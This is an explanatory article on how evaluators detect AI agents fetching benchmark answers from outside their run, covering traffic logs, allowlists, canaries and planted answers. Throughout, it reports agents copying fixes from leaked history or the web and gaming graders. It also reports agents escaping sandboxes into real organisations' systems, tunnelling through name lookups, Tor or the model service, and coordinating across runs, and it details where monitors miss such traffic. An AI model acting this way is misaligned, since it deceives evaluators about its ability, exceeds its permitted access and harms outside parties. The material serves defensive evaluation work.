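# Detecting benchmark answer retrieval from outside the run: network monitoring, planted canaries and post-run boundary checks

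## How a benchmark run can reach its own answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and outside evaluators use to measure and compare AI systems. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files and often searching the web. An agent can also reach the answers with these tools, because most benchmark tasks have a known solution in a file or on a web page. Evaluators have caught agents doing this during tests of software repair, computer security, medicine and general knowledge. To detect it, an evaluator can read the record of the agent's work or collect evidence that does not depend on that record: logs of network traffic, distinctive values hidden among the answers, and checks after the run that the agent stayed within its limits.

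A run is one execution of one AI system, in one harness, on one benchmark or task. The harness is the software that gives the system its task and tools and collects its answer. The system usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The boundary is the set of controls that limit what the system can reach from the sandbox (network rules, mounted files, credentials). The answer key is whatever the evaluator grades against: reference answers, hidden tests or, in security contests, a secret string called a flag. The transcript records the system's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic lists "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for it.

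An agent asked to repair a security flaw in open-source software can search the web for the bug, open the page where the software's developers published their own patch, and write much the same thing. Its patch passes the tests and earns the same score as one written by an agent that found the fault by reading the code. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) report such a case in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They gave the coding agent Claude Code a flaw in a Go-language package called xz and left its web tools on, as they are by default. The agent's first four tool calls after reading the bug description were all web fetches, and the last of them retrieved the developers' fix. Evaluators need some record other than the score to detect this kind of lookup. Here the transcript was enough, because the agent cited the page it had copied from.

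Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured how much access to an answer changes a model's score. They put the same 135 questions to three fairly small language models under three conditions: with only the permitted material, with an extra source that stated the right answer, and with a matching source that stated a wrong one. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, so the scores depended on which answer the source gave, not just on having more text. That gap combines the help of a right answer with the harm of a wrong one. Access to answers can also hide differences between models. One model led a smaller one from the same family by 5.0 points on the permitted material, but the lead disappeared once both could see the answers.

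### Three routes to the answers

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify retrieval during the run by the barrier between the agent and the answer. The answer may already be in the agent's environment, it may be on the web, which the agent is allowed to use, or the agent may have to break through its isolation to reach it.

Answers mostly end up in the environment by accident, because of how the benchmark was packaged. Software benchmarks often reuse real bugs that a project fixed long ago, and the sandbox holds a copy of the project as it stood just before the fix. If the benchmark's builders copy the project's whole version history, usually stored in git, and only set the files back to the earlier date, the later fix is still on the disk and can be retrieved with a command or two. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior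 Through Agent Trajectories*, found this in the public containers of SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 software repair tasks. They ran the benchmark with internet access off, once in the containers as released and once in copies with identical working files but no later history. The success rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same problem in a related multilingual benchmark, where the image-building code had cleaned the history of Python projects only. After a full cleanup, none of eight models scored higher than before, and Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points.

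An agent can also find answers outside the history. In an early version of their harness, Le and colleagues let the agent read a directory that also held the evaluator's files, including the reference patch. When they re-created that set-up for a bug in PHP, the agent's first six tool calls all went to the directory, and its edits were identical to the reference.

An agent with web access can find benchmark answers without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Someone had uploaded a public copy of the exam, with answers, to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the copy, and submitted the copy's. To check that the affected questions were not simply easy,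 Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked those questions again. Accuracy dropped by about 15%.

Blocking one site gives little protection, however. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that found the answer to a medical exam question on Chegg, a study-help site, and abandoned its own reasoning in favor of it. Such questions circulate on forums, revision sites and question banks, and a blocklist is unlikely to cover them all. A single benchmark can also leak by more than one route. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw OpenAI's GPT-5 fetch a flag for Cybench, a benchmark of past security contests, from an online write-up. CAISI also found that agents had come across a Cybench solution in a configuration file left in the environment by mistake.

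The remaining route is for the model to break out of its sandbox. Angulo and colleagues cite one disclosed incident as evidence for this route. In July 2026, models being tested on the cyber-attack benchmark ExploitGym escaped their sandbox and broke into another company's systems, though accounts differ on whether they were looking for the answers. The incident shows that isolation can fail against a capable system, but not how often it does.

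Each route needs a different defence. An agent can still look up answers on the web after the environment has been cleared of them. Cutting the network leaves any fix that is already on the disk, and it doesn't stop an agent that defeats the isolation. Le and colleagues point out that removing an agent's web search tool may not close the web route, because the agent can still download a page from the command line if the sandbox lets the traffic through.

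### What counts as retrieval

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for CAISI, call this behaviour solution contamination, which they define as a model accessing information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. In CAISI's longer account, the access is improper if the information goes beyond both what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real situation that the task imitates. A programmer fixing a bug at work cannot copy a fix that nobody has written yet, so an agent that copies one during a benchmark run has not shown how it would do the job.

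The test leaves some cases open. Le and colleagues gave an agent a bug whose description mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent looked up that issue in the project's history and found a commit containing the change it needed. They count this as leakage, though they grant that a developer would have done the same. If a developer at that date could have read the commit, CAISI's definition would seem to allow it. Benchmarks that test searching raise a similar difficulty, since the agent is supposed to find things. Han and colleagues treat finding facts on the web as part of the task, but rule out material derived from the test set itself, such as a copy of the question with its answer.

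None of these definitions depends on the model's motive. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, holds that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a measurement's validity, and that whether the model understood it was breaking a rule is a separate issue. Angulo and colleagues agree. An agent that finds the fix by accident during an ordinary history search spoils the measurement as much as one that went looking for it.

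Training contamination, the older and better-known problem, occurs when test questions, or material close to them, enter a model's training data, so that the model has already learned something about the answers before the test. The usual remedies are to keep the test set private, filter it out of the training data, or write questions about events later than the data. These remedies don't affect an agent that looks up the answer during the test. CAISI notes that solution contamination can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model and so cannot have been in its training data.

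Grader gaming is closer to retrieval, and people often call both "cheating" or "reward hacking". In one of CAISI's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program in which an internal check failed under certain conditions. It passed the tests by disabling the check, without learning anything about the correct repair. Angulo and colleagues separate the two by whether the act changes the system's knowledge of the answer or the scorer's treatment of an answer that is already settled. By that rule, an agent that reads a hidden test has retrieved part of the answer key, while an agent that rewrites the test has gamed the grader. Isolation and transcript review work against retrieval, but grader gaming calls for a better scorer, so an evaluator who records only that "something was wrong" does not know which to fix. One run can involve both, in which case it needs two entries.

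### Why a benchmark's authors cannot rule it out

Training contamination depends on the dataset and the training data, and Angulo and colleagues argue that one can assess it once, at release, and rely on the result afterwards. They say retrieval depends on the specific model, the harness and the time of the run. The evidence supports each of these points.

How much a leak inflates a score depends on the model. Removing the leaked history from the SWE-Bench-Pro containers lowered Opus 4.6's score by nearly seven points, while the score of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, from 50.15% to 50.10%. Both models had equal access to that history, but only Opus 4.6 made much use of it.

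The instructions also affect whether a model finds leaked answers. Gupta and colleagues added a few lines to the prompt of an open-weight model, Qwen3.6 27B, telling it to consult the git history before editing any file. Its score in the leaky containers rose from 51.40% to 66.81%, against 49.68% in clean ones. With its normal prompt, the model had therefore shown hardly any sign of a leak. The search tool has an effect as well. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using their own companies' web search, almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because those tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

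Even a test set that was private at release becomes retrievable once someone posts a copy online, so a model evaluated a year later may have access to answers that were not on the web earlier.

Benchmark authors can help by shipping clean environments, but many have not. Of the thirteen security repair benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, six kept the full project history, including the fixes. Authors also do not control the network rules or the choice of model when someone else runs the benchmark, so whoever produces the score has to establish whether retrieval took place and report the finding with the score. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form for this.

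### Records from inside and outside the run

When an answer came from the environment or the open web, the transcript will often show the history search or the address of the page. CAISI found its cases, a small share of the runs it examined, by searching old transcripts with an AI tool. But the transcript is recorded inside the run. It covers only what the harness captures, and the agent may have access to it.

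Transcripts can omit requests sent by the agent's software even when nobody has tampered with them. Le and colleagues noticed that some of their runs took far longer than the commands in them could explain. They found the cause, which was missing from the transcripts, in the log of a proxy that relayed requests between the agent and the AI models it called. Before every command, Claude Code was sending a safety query to another model that the proxy had no route to, and waiting about two minutes for the query to time out. The queries gave the agent no answers, but the delays added up, especially on large projects, and could make a run time out and look like a failure of the model.

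Tampering is the more serious worry, especially when the agent has defeated the isolation, because a system that can get through the boundary may also be able to alter the record of what it did there. Angulo and colleagues conclude that such a system's account can't be relied on to show that the boundary held, and they ask evaluators to record evidence about the boundary separately from transcript review.

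Boundary monitoring covers three methods. Egress monitoring records the network traffic leaving the sandbox, at a point the agent does not control, and checks it for contact with places the run should not have reached. A canary is a unique value that the evaluator plants where an honest solver would not meet it, such as a deliberately wrong entry in the answer key. If that value appears in the agent's work, it shows that the agent had access to the key. Boundary verification checks after the run that the isolation was in force throughout.

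"Evidence from outside the run" means evidence gathered somewhere the agent can't reach, even if it is gathered while the agent is working. A traffic log, for example, counts as outside evidence because the agent can't reach the machine that writes it. If the agent gains control of that machine, the log is no more reliable than the transcript.

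## Monitoring traffic at the network edge

An agent that looks up an answer on the web has to send a request out of its sandbox through servers that the evaluator runs. What the evaluator learns from monitoring these requests depends on which servers log them and whether those servers can decrypt them.

### The path of one request

When an agent runs a command to download a page from a code-hosting site, its software sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that translates names into the numerical addresses computers use to find each other on the internet. The resolver can log the time, the sandbox that sent the query, the name and the address it returned. The log does not show which page the agent wanted or whether the agent then connected to the site. If the software already has the numerical address, it sends no query and the log has no entry.

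The request then goes to a proxy, a server that makes outside connections for the sandbox. (In many set-ups the proxy also does the name lookup, so the resolver's log lists the proxy as the source instead of the sandbox.) Nearly all web traffic is encrypted between the user's software and the site, so an ordinary proxy can't read the content or the rest of the web address after the site's name, which identifies the page or file. It can still log the site's name, the time and duration of the connection, the number of bytes sent in each direction, and whether it allowed the connection.

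An evaluator can see the full address and content of each request by having the proxy decrypt the traffic. This requires installing a certificate in the sandbox so that the software there accepts the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy decrypts each request, logs it, and encrypts it again before forwarding it. However, some programs reject the proxy's certificate and stop working, which can make a model fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. The log also contains passwords, access keys and copies of the answers, so the evaluator has to guard it closely.

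The request finally leaves through a gateway, the machine that joins the sandbox's network to the internet. The gateway logs the numerical addresses at both ends, the time and the byte counts, but no page addresses or content. A numerical address alone is weak evidence of which site was visited, because large hosting companies serve thousands of sites from the same few addresses. The gateway log is useful mainly because, if the gateway is the only way out of the network, the log includes traffic that bypassed the proxy. A connection that appears in the gateway log but not in the proxy log left the sandbox by a path the evaluator did not intend.

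### Allowlists and refused requests

If a run needs no outside connections, any outside traffic is a warning sign. Many runs do need some, most often to install software packages. These runs usually operate under a default-deny rule, which blocks every connection except those to a short list of approved hosts, called the allowlist. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by Jain from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a harness whose proxy lets the agent fetch software dependencies from listed package registries and blocks everything else. Jain calls the proxy a best-effort control.

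Cursor's team reran SWE-Bench-Pro in this harness and also removed the later project history. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because the team restricted web access and removed the history at the same time, the separate effect of each is unknown. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, although Gupta and colleagues had measured a loss of nearly seven points for the same model when they removed only the history. The two teams used different harnesses, and prompts also matter; Jain reports that the model searched for existing fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

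An allowlist fails if a host on it holds the answers. In August 2026 the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got through a cybersecurity test this way. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed a set of package-maintenance sites, including the code-hosting site GitHub. The model probed the network, found that it could reach GitHub, copied the benchmark's official repository and read the solution in it.

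Frontier had built the test with Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier called the access a leak in the sandbox, while AISI placed the responsibility on Inspect's users. Either way, the network was enforcing its rules as written, so a log of refused connections would have looked normal. Only a check of the permitted traffic would have revealed the copied repository.

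Evaluators have practical reasons for allowing access to GitHub. The AI company Poolside considered blocking it after its agents went there for reference solutions, but the software that set up the agent and checked its answers also needed the site, according to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. One solution is to run the setup and checking on other machines, so that the agent's sandbox never needs the connection.

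Package registries can also hold answers. CAISI used to run SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source libraries, with internet access so that agents could install dependencies. It found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used the package installer to download the latest version of the library it was repairing, then read the corrected code. An allowlist that permits the whole registry would allow that download, so the evaluator also has to restrict versions, for example by serving packages from a local copy frozen at the date of the bug.

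The log records what an agent tried to reach and when, even if the request was refused. There could be many such entries, since CAISI found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI, in its own cybersecurity tests, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempting out-of-scope or prohibited actions in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Not all of these attempts involved the network, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a traffic log would contain.

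Refused requests are mainly useful as a cue to check what the agent did next, since a blocked agent may try another route. They don't establish bad intent, because package installers routinely check for updates and agent software sends its own requests, such as the safety queries that Le and colleagues found were causing their unexplained delays. An evaluator can identify this background traffic by running the harness on a trivial task and logging the requests.

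### Tying traffic to one run

A large evaluation may have thousands of sandboxes running at once behind the same proxy and gateway. An evaluator can use a log entry as evidence about a score only if they can tell which run produced the entry.

The usual method is to give each sandbox its own network address or proxy login and to keep a table of which run held each one and when. An address that the host machine assigns is safer than a login stored in the sandbox, because an agent can read the login and another run could end up using it. Some harnesses start several sandboxes for a single run, so the table needs an entry for each sandbox.

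Addresses are often reused within seconds, so the proxy's clock has to agree with the clock used to record when runs start and end. Suppose run A ends at 14:02:10 and run B receives the same address at 14:02:40. If the proxy's clock is one minute slow, a download by run B at 14:03:00 appears in the log at 14:02:00, and the evaluator blames run A.

The evaluator also has to be able to trace traffic through a proxy to the sandbox that sent it. When a proxy opens a connection for a sandbox, the gateway records the proxy as the source. The gateway's log can then show a large download, but the evaluator has to match it with the proxy's log, by time and size, to identify the sandbox.

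### From traffic to evidence of retrieval

The log entries for a run can show an attempt, a contact or retrieval. An attempt is a request that got no response from outside. A contact is an exchange with an outside service. Retrieval means that answer information came back to the agent.

Monitors can miss a breach if they treat a request that reached an outside service as a failed attempt. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI reached a public chatbot that its network rules should have blocked. OpenAI then reviewed its alerts and found that it had rated some of them as less serious than they were. According to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, OpenAI had in some cases assumed that the outside access failed because the agent didn't get the information it wanted, even though the requests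 had reached services outside the isolated environment.

A model can also breach the network boundary seriously without retrieving an answer. OpenAI describes a case, quoted on the blog thezvi, from an internal test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model got past restrictions on outside access and posted its results to GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to the company's Slack. That breach alone does not make its score wrong, because the model sent data out and nothing in the account suggests that it fetched a solution.

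To show retrieval, an evaluator needs to connect the traffic to the answer key, and the simplest way is by the traffic's destination. The evaluator lists the places known to hold the benchmark, such as its repository, public copies and published write-ups, and searches the log for them. One list for the whole benchmark is seldom enough. In 57% of the 731 Opus 4.8 trajectories that Jain examined, the model found the fix on the public web, in the merged change or the corrected source file. Each task therefore needs its own entries for the project and the page where its developers published the fix. Even then, the list will miss copies that nobody has found.

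When the proxy does not decrypt traffic, download size can strengthen the evidence that a run retrieved benchmark answers. Encryption hides a file's contents but hardly changes its length, so a transfer that closely matches the size of the benchmark's solution archive is suspicious. This works for large, distinctive files. A patch of a few kilobytes is hard to distinguish by size from a small web page, and compression or an interrupted download can make the comparison unreliable even for a large file.

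The content of the traffic provides the strongest evidence. An evaluator with a decrypting proxy can unpack any downloaded archives, then compare the files with the answer key or search them for particular answers. A match is more reliable when the answer is distinctive, such as a flag of thirty random characters, because answers like the letter B or the number 42 appear in many unrelated pages.

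In a hypothetical run, an agent has to fix a bug in an open-source library. The network rules allow traffic to a package registry, the service that runs the AI model, and a code-hosting site that someone left on the list by mistake. The proxy decrypts traffic to the code-hosting site and passes the rest through unread. The benchmark's 6.2 MB solution archive is on the code-hosting site.

| Time | Logged by | Log entry | Data received | Grade |
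|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03:12 | Resolver | Query for the name of a dataset site; resolver refused it and sent nothing onward | None | Attempt |
| 10:03:40 | Proxy | Connection to a search engine; proxy refused it | None | Attempt |
| 10:05:02 | Proxy | Encrypted connection to the package registry | 1.4 MB | Contact |
| 10:09:27 | Proxy | Benchmark's front page on the code-hosting site; no match with the answer key | 38 KB | Contact |
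| 10:10:05 | Proxy | Solution archive on the code-hosting site; content matches the answer key | 6.2 MB | Retrieval |
| 10:12:30 | Gateway | Encrypted connection to the model service | 3.1 MB | Contact |

The archive download shows retrieval because the proxy could decrypt it. Without decryption, the log would show only that 6.2 MB had arrived from a code-hosting site. An evaluator should grade that as contact, note that the size matches the archive, and look for confirmation elsewhere.

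The package download is harder to judge because the encrypted connection looks the same whether the agent fetched a dependency that the task requires or a later release of the library that already contains the fix. Every run produces traffic to the model service. The two refused requests gave the agent no information, but they show that it tried to reach a dataset site and a search engine seven minutes before it downloaded the archive.

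Even clear evidence of retrieval does not show that the agent needed the answer. Jain's audit found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful repairs on SWE-Bench-Pro used a retrieved fix, which at a score of 87.1% is about 55 of every 100 tasks. Yet the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor's team blocked access to the web and the project history, which suggests that the model could have solved most of those tasks on its own. Traffic logs can show which results no longer measure ability, but measuring how much the score was inflated requires a rerun with that access blocked.

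### Permitted services and shared caches

An agent can retrieve an answer without connecting to the site that holds it if a service it is allowed to use will fetch the page for it. The AI model is often such a service. It usually runs on its developer's internet-connected servers, so even an "offline" sandbox needs a connection to them.

In August 2026, while preparing an experiment on monitoring, the AI company Prime Intellect found that an agent with web access turned off could still get information from the web through its connection to the model service. The company had put a code word in a public repository and given agents a copy of the project from before the word was added, with the later history removed. The agents should have had no way to find the word, but Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* reports that one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted it. After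 its direct requests to outside sites all failed, the agent had the model service search the web and fetch pages for it.

When an agent asks its model service to fetch an outside address, the traffic at the network edge looks like ordinary traffic between an agent and its model. The only unusual entries would be the agent's refused attempts to reach outside addresses directly. The useful evidence is in the relay that passes requests from the sandbox to the model service, because the relay handles each request in readable form and can log any outside address the agent asks the service to fetch.

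Prime Intellect fixed the problem in its evaluation software, which now applies the run's allowlist to fetch requests that pass through the relay and sends the list to the provider for tools such as web search. Meridian Labs made similar changes to Inspect. The evaluator still depends on the provider to enforce the list for tools that run on the provider's side, because those fetches never cross the evaluator's network.

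A shared cache can also hide retrievals from the gateway. Many organisations store software packages internally so that each sandbox doesn't have to download its own copy. The first time a sandbox requests a package, the cache fetches it from outside, and the gateway records the cache as the source of the request. When another run requests the same package later, the cache supplies its stored copy and no traffic leaves the network. If the package contains an answer, the gateway's log has one entry for two retrievals and doesn't link either of them to a run. The evaluator can recover both retrievals if the cache logs which sandbox made each request.

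Agents can also use a cache that accepts uploads to pass information to one another. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* relays an Axios account of OpenAI models that used an internal package repository to exchange requests and answers between training samples that were supposed to be isolated. Such exchanges need not cross the network edge, so they might never appear in a gateway log.

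Shared services are also targets because they often have the outside access that the sandboxes lack. After the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company designed its new controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet.

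### Name lookups and encrypted content

A name lookup can exchange a small amount of data with outside servers even when the proxy and gateway refuse every other connection. If a resolver doesn't have the address for a name, it forwards the query to servers outside the network and returns their reply. Evaluators sometimes block web traffic but leave lookups working because they assume lookups are harmless.

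The agent in OpenAI's September incident reached the chatbot through the name-lookup system while trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues and fragments of text. OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services this way. Mediafax reports that the company has since limited lookups to a short list of domains and record types and begun adding detection for abnormal lookup traffic. It also added two independent blocks, either of which should stop this kind of access on its own.

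In that incident, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

Encrypted connections can hide the real destination of traffic as well as its content. A tunnelling service carries other traffic inside a single connection, and an anonymity network passes traffic through a chain of relays. In both cases, the evaluator's log lists only the first server contacted. The evaluator can still treat contact with such a service as a warning sign, because few benchmark tasks require one.

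AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that the institute discovered in its own tests through a warning of this kind. The institute was running simulated network attacks and had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. The evaluation team reviewed the activity and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

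The agents were trying to break into the simulated network through real people and services rather than look up a published answer, but the case is still informative about monitoring. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. Internet access was open by design, so a connection to GitHub was not unusual, and the agent drew attention only when it used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI says that its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

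The case also shows that matching every connection to the right run may not reveal that one run's information came from another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In its August account of third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

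### Networks left open by mistake

Evaluators can also believe that a network is closed when it is open, as happened in security tests that the company Irregular built for several AI developers. Anthropic told Claude models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations while trying to complete their exercises (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI reported a similar incident from Irregular's tests, and Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* says that Meta did too.

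In one of Anthropic's cases and in OpenAI's, the fictional company that the model had to attack shared its name with a real website. The resolver's log can reveal this, because it shows a public internet address beside a name that should exist only inside the exercise. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets online. Someone reading the log of a network meant to have no outside connections would probably notice that much traffic.

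Nobody noticed the open connection at the time, and Anthropic learned of it only in late July, when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the ExploitGym incident. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't detected the intrusions either.

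Establishing from transcripts which runs had network access can take a lot of work. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access, including a fourth incident from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses and web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. An evaluator with a complete gateway log tied to individual runs could simply search it for the runs that had exchanged traffic with the internet.

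None of the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI describe from Irregular's tests involved fetching a published answer. But the same open connection would have let an agent look one up, so evaluators cannot defend a benchmark score from such an environment by claiming the environment was offline.

### When the log is quiet

A log may have no suspicious entries because the agent made no suspicious requests, because it sent them over a path without a sensor, or because the sensor had stopped working.

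A failed proxy and an inactive agent can leave the same empty proxy log. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that an internal OpenAI model lost the use of its sandbox's proxy, then wrote its own network code and probed cloud services to find another way to the internet. An evaluator with only the proxy's log would have no record of these attempts. A gateway log would cover attempts to bypass the proxy, but requests to services inside the cloud provider's network may not pass through the gateway.

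An evaluator therefore needs a list of the paths that were open to the agent, and which of them had a working sensor for the whole run, to interpret a log that shows no suspicious traffic. The list should include name lookups, the proxy, direct connections through the gateway, the model service and any shared caches. If the only sensor was on the proxy, the evaluator can report that no suspicious traffic went through the proxy, but not that the run was "offline" or "clean". Separate checks after the run are needed to establish whether the sensors and rules were working.

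Even a complete record of network traffic won't show a model reading an answer that was already on the disk. In 9% of the Opus 4.8 trajectories that Jain examined (about 66 of 731), the model took the fix from the project history on the disk.

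## Canaries planted in answer keys

A canary planted in an answer key can reveal that an agent read the key from disk, which a traffic log can't. Angulo and colleagues recommend canaries because they make retrieval detectable after the fact. If an agent copies a planted answer, the canary appears in its submission even if the agent has tampered with its transcript.

### Four devices with one name

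AI researchers use "canary" for several different devices. (The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.)

The oldest canary in AI testing is a marker string meant to keep test data out of training sets. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks released in 2022, put a unique string in its task files so that developers could drop any document containing it from their training data. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, recommends such a string in the main evaluation code and in all public prompt and data files. Benchmark authors can also use the string to find out which models trained on the test. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, still puts one on every item. The string is detected when a developer's filter finds it or when someone gets a model to recite it.

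Marker strings are poor evidence that an agent retrieved answers during a run, because they often accompany the questions, where an honest agent may see them. They can also help an agent cheat. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the string was also the password to the encrypted answers, and an agent used it to decrypt them.

Hidden random values are better suited to catching retrieval. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) propose placing them in parts of the test environment that an honest solver has no reason to look at. The evaluator then searches the submission and the harness's records for these values, and should no longer trust the score if the agent has reproduced one. The paper focuses mainly on security benchmarks, which test the skills an agent would need to break into the benchmark itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues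 also suggest telling an agent to cheat, giving it a budget of, say, $10,000, and seeing whether it can compromise the environment. An evaluator could use the same exercise to test the canaries, and add one to any route the agent took to the answers without touching a canary.

An alerting token notifies its owner when someone opens or uses it. It might be a fake password, a fake access key or a document that contacts the owner's server when opened. The owner can receive the alert during the run and stop the run. However, a fake password triggers an alert only when the agent tries to log in with it, not when the agent reads it. A document that contacts an internet server also can't send an alert from a sandbox with no outside connections. A fake login for a service inside the test network avoids that problem.

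*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested where to put such tokens. A small language model had to extract records from a mock service that leaked a working access key on a debugging page. When the decoys were elsewhere on the service, the model ignored them and used the real key. Ghifiardi ran each of the two decoy set-ups only once. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one. A different small model used the fake key in 19 of 20 runs, and the service cut the model off each time. This suggests putting canaries in the answer key itself, where an agent looking for answers will find them, rather than in a decoy file next to it.

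A planted answer is a deliberately wrong or distinctive entry in the answer key. A submission that matches it suggests copying from the key, and the evaluator sees the match when grading. In a software benchmark, the entry could be a reference patch that works but gives a variable a strange name. In a multiple-choice test, it has to be a wrong option, which an honest solver might also choose, so a single match is weak evidence of copying.

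Planted answers have precedents in computer security. A honeypot is a fake system with no legitimate users, so its owner can treat any visitor as suspect. In the early 2000s Lance Spitzner and others applied the idea to single pieces of data, such as a fake customer record, which they called honeytokens. In 2013 Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed honeywords, which are decoy passwords stored next to each user's real one. A thief who steals and cracks the password file can't tell which password is real, and an attempt to log in with a decoy reveals the theft. A separate server keeps the record of which password is real. An evaluator who plants false answers likewise has to keep the list of them where the agent can't reach it.

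### How many matches are enough

Suppose an evaluator plants m wrong answers, and an honest solver matches each one with probability q, independently of the others. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of k or more is:

P(k or more matches) = Σ C(m, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(m − i), summed from i = k to i = m

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m planted answers.

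The table compares an honest solver with systems that copy each planted answer with a probability of 30% or 10%. It assumes 20 planted answers and a q of 2%, which would be about right for a model that gets 82% of ten-option questions right. Such a model picks a wrong option 18% of the time, and if the evaluator planted one of the nine wrong options at random, the chance of a match is 18% divided by nine.

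| Matches needed to flag a run | Chance of flagging an honest solver | Chance of flagging a system that copies 30% | Chance of flagging a system that copies 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 99% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 96% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 89% | 13% |

Three matches is a reasonable threshold for a single run. But at a false alarm rate of 0.7%, there is about an even chance of flagging at least one of 100 honest runs. An evaluator who screens many runs therefore needs a higher threshold, and more planted answers to keep the test sensitive. With 40 planted answers and a threshold of four, the false alarm rate is 0.8%, and the chance of catching a system that copies 10% of answers rises from 32% to 58%.

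The right threshold also depends on the model. A model that gets only 40% of the questions right makes more mistakes, so it matches each planted answer about 6.7% of the time. With 20 planted answers and a threshold of three, the evaluator would wrongly flag it in about 15% of runs. False flags are even more likely if the evaluator picks the planted answers by hand and happens to choose common mistakes.

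*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect models that trained on a test set, with a false alarm rate that can be calculated without knowing how a model makes mistakes. The method adds each of several odd phrases to a different group of questions and labels every question in a group with the same randomly chosen option. A model that trained on the test learns to give that option whenever it sees the phrase. A model that never saw the labels may also favour some option for each phrase, but because the labels were chosen at random, its option matches the label with probability 1/K, where K is the number of options. The number of matches among B phrases is therefore binomial, with B trials and probability 1/K, whichever options the model favours.

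Cheng and colleagues tested five models on ten-option questions, before and after training them on the doctored test. With one planted phrase, two untrained models matched it by luck. With eight phrases, no untrained model matched more than one, while every trained model matched at least seven. An untrained model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching seven or more.

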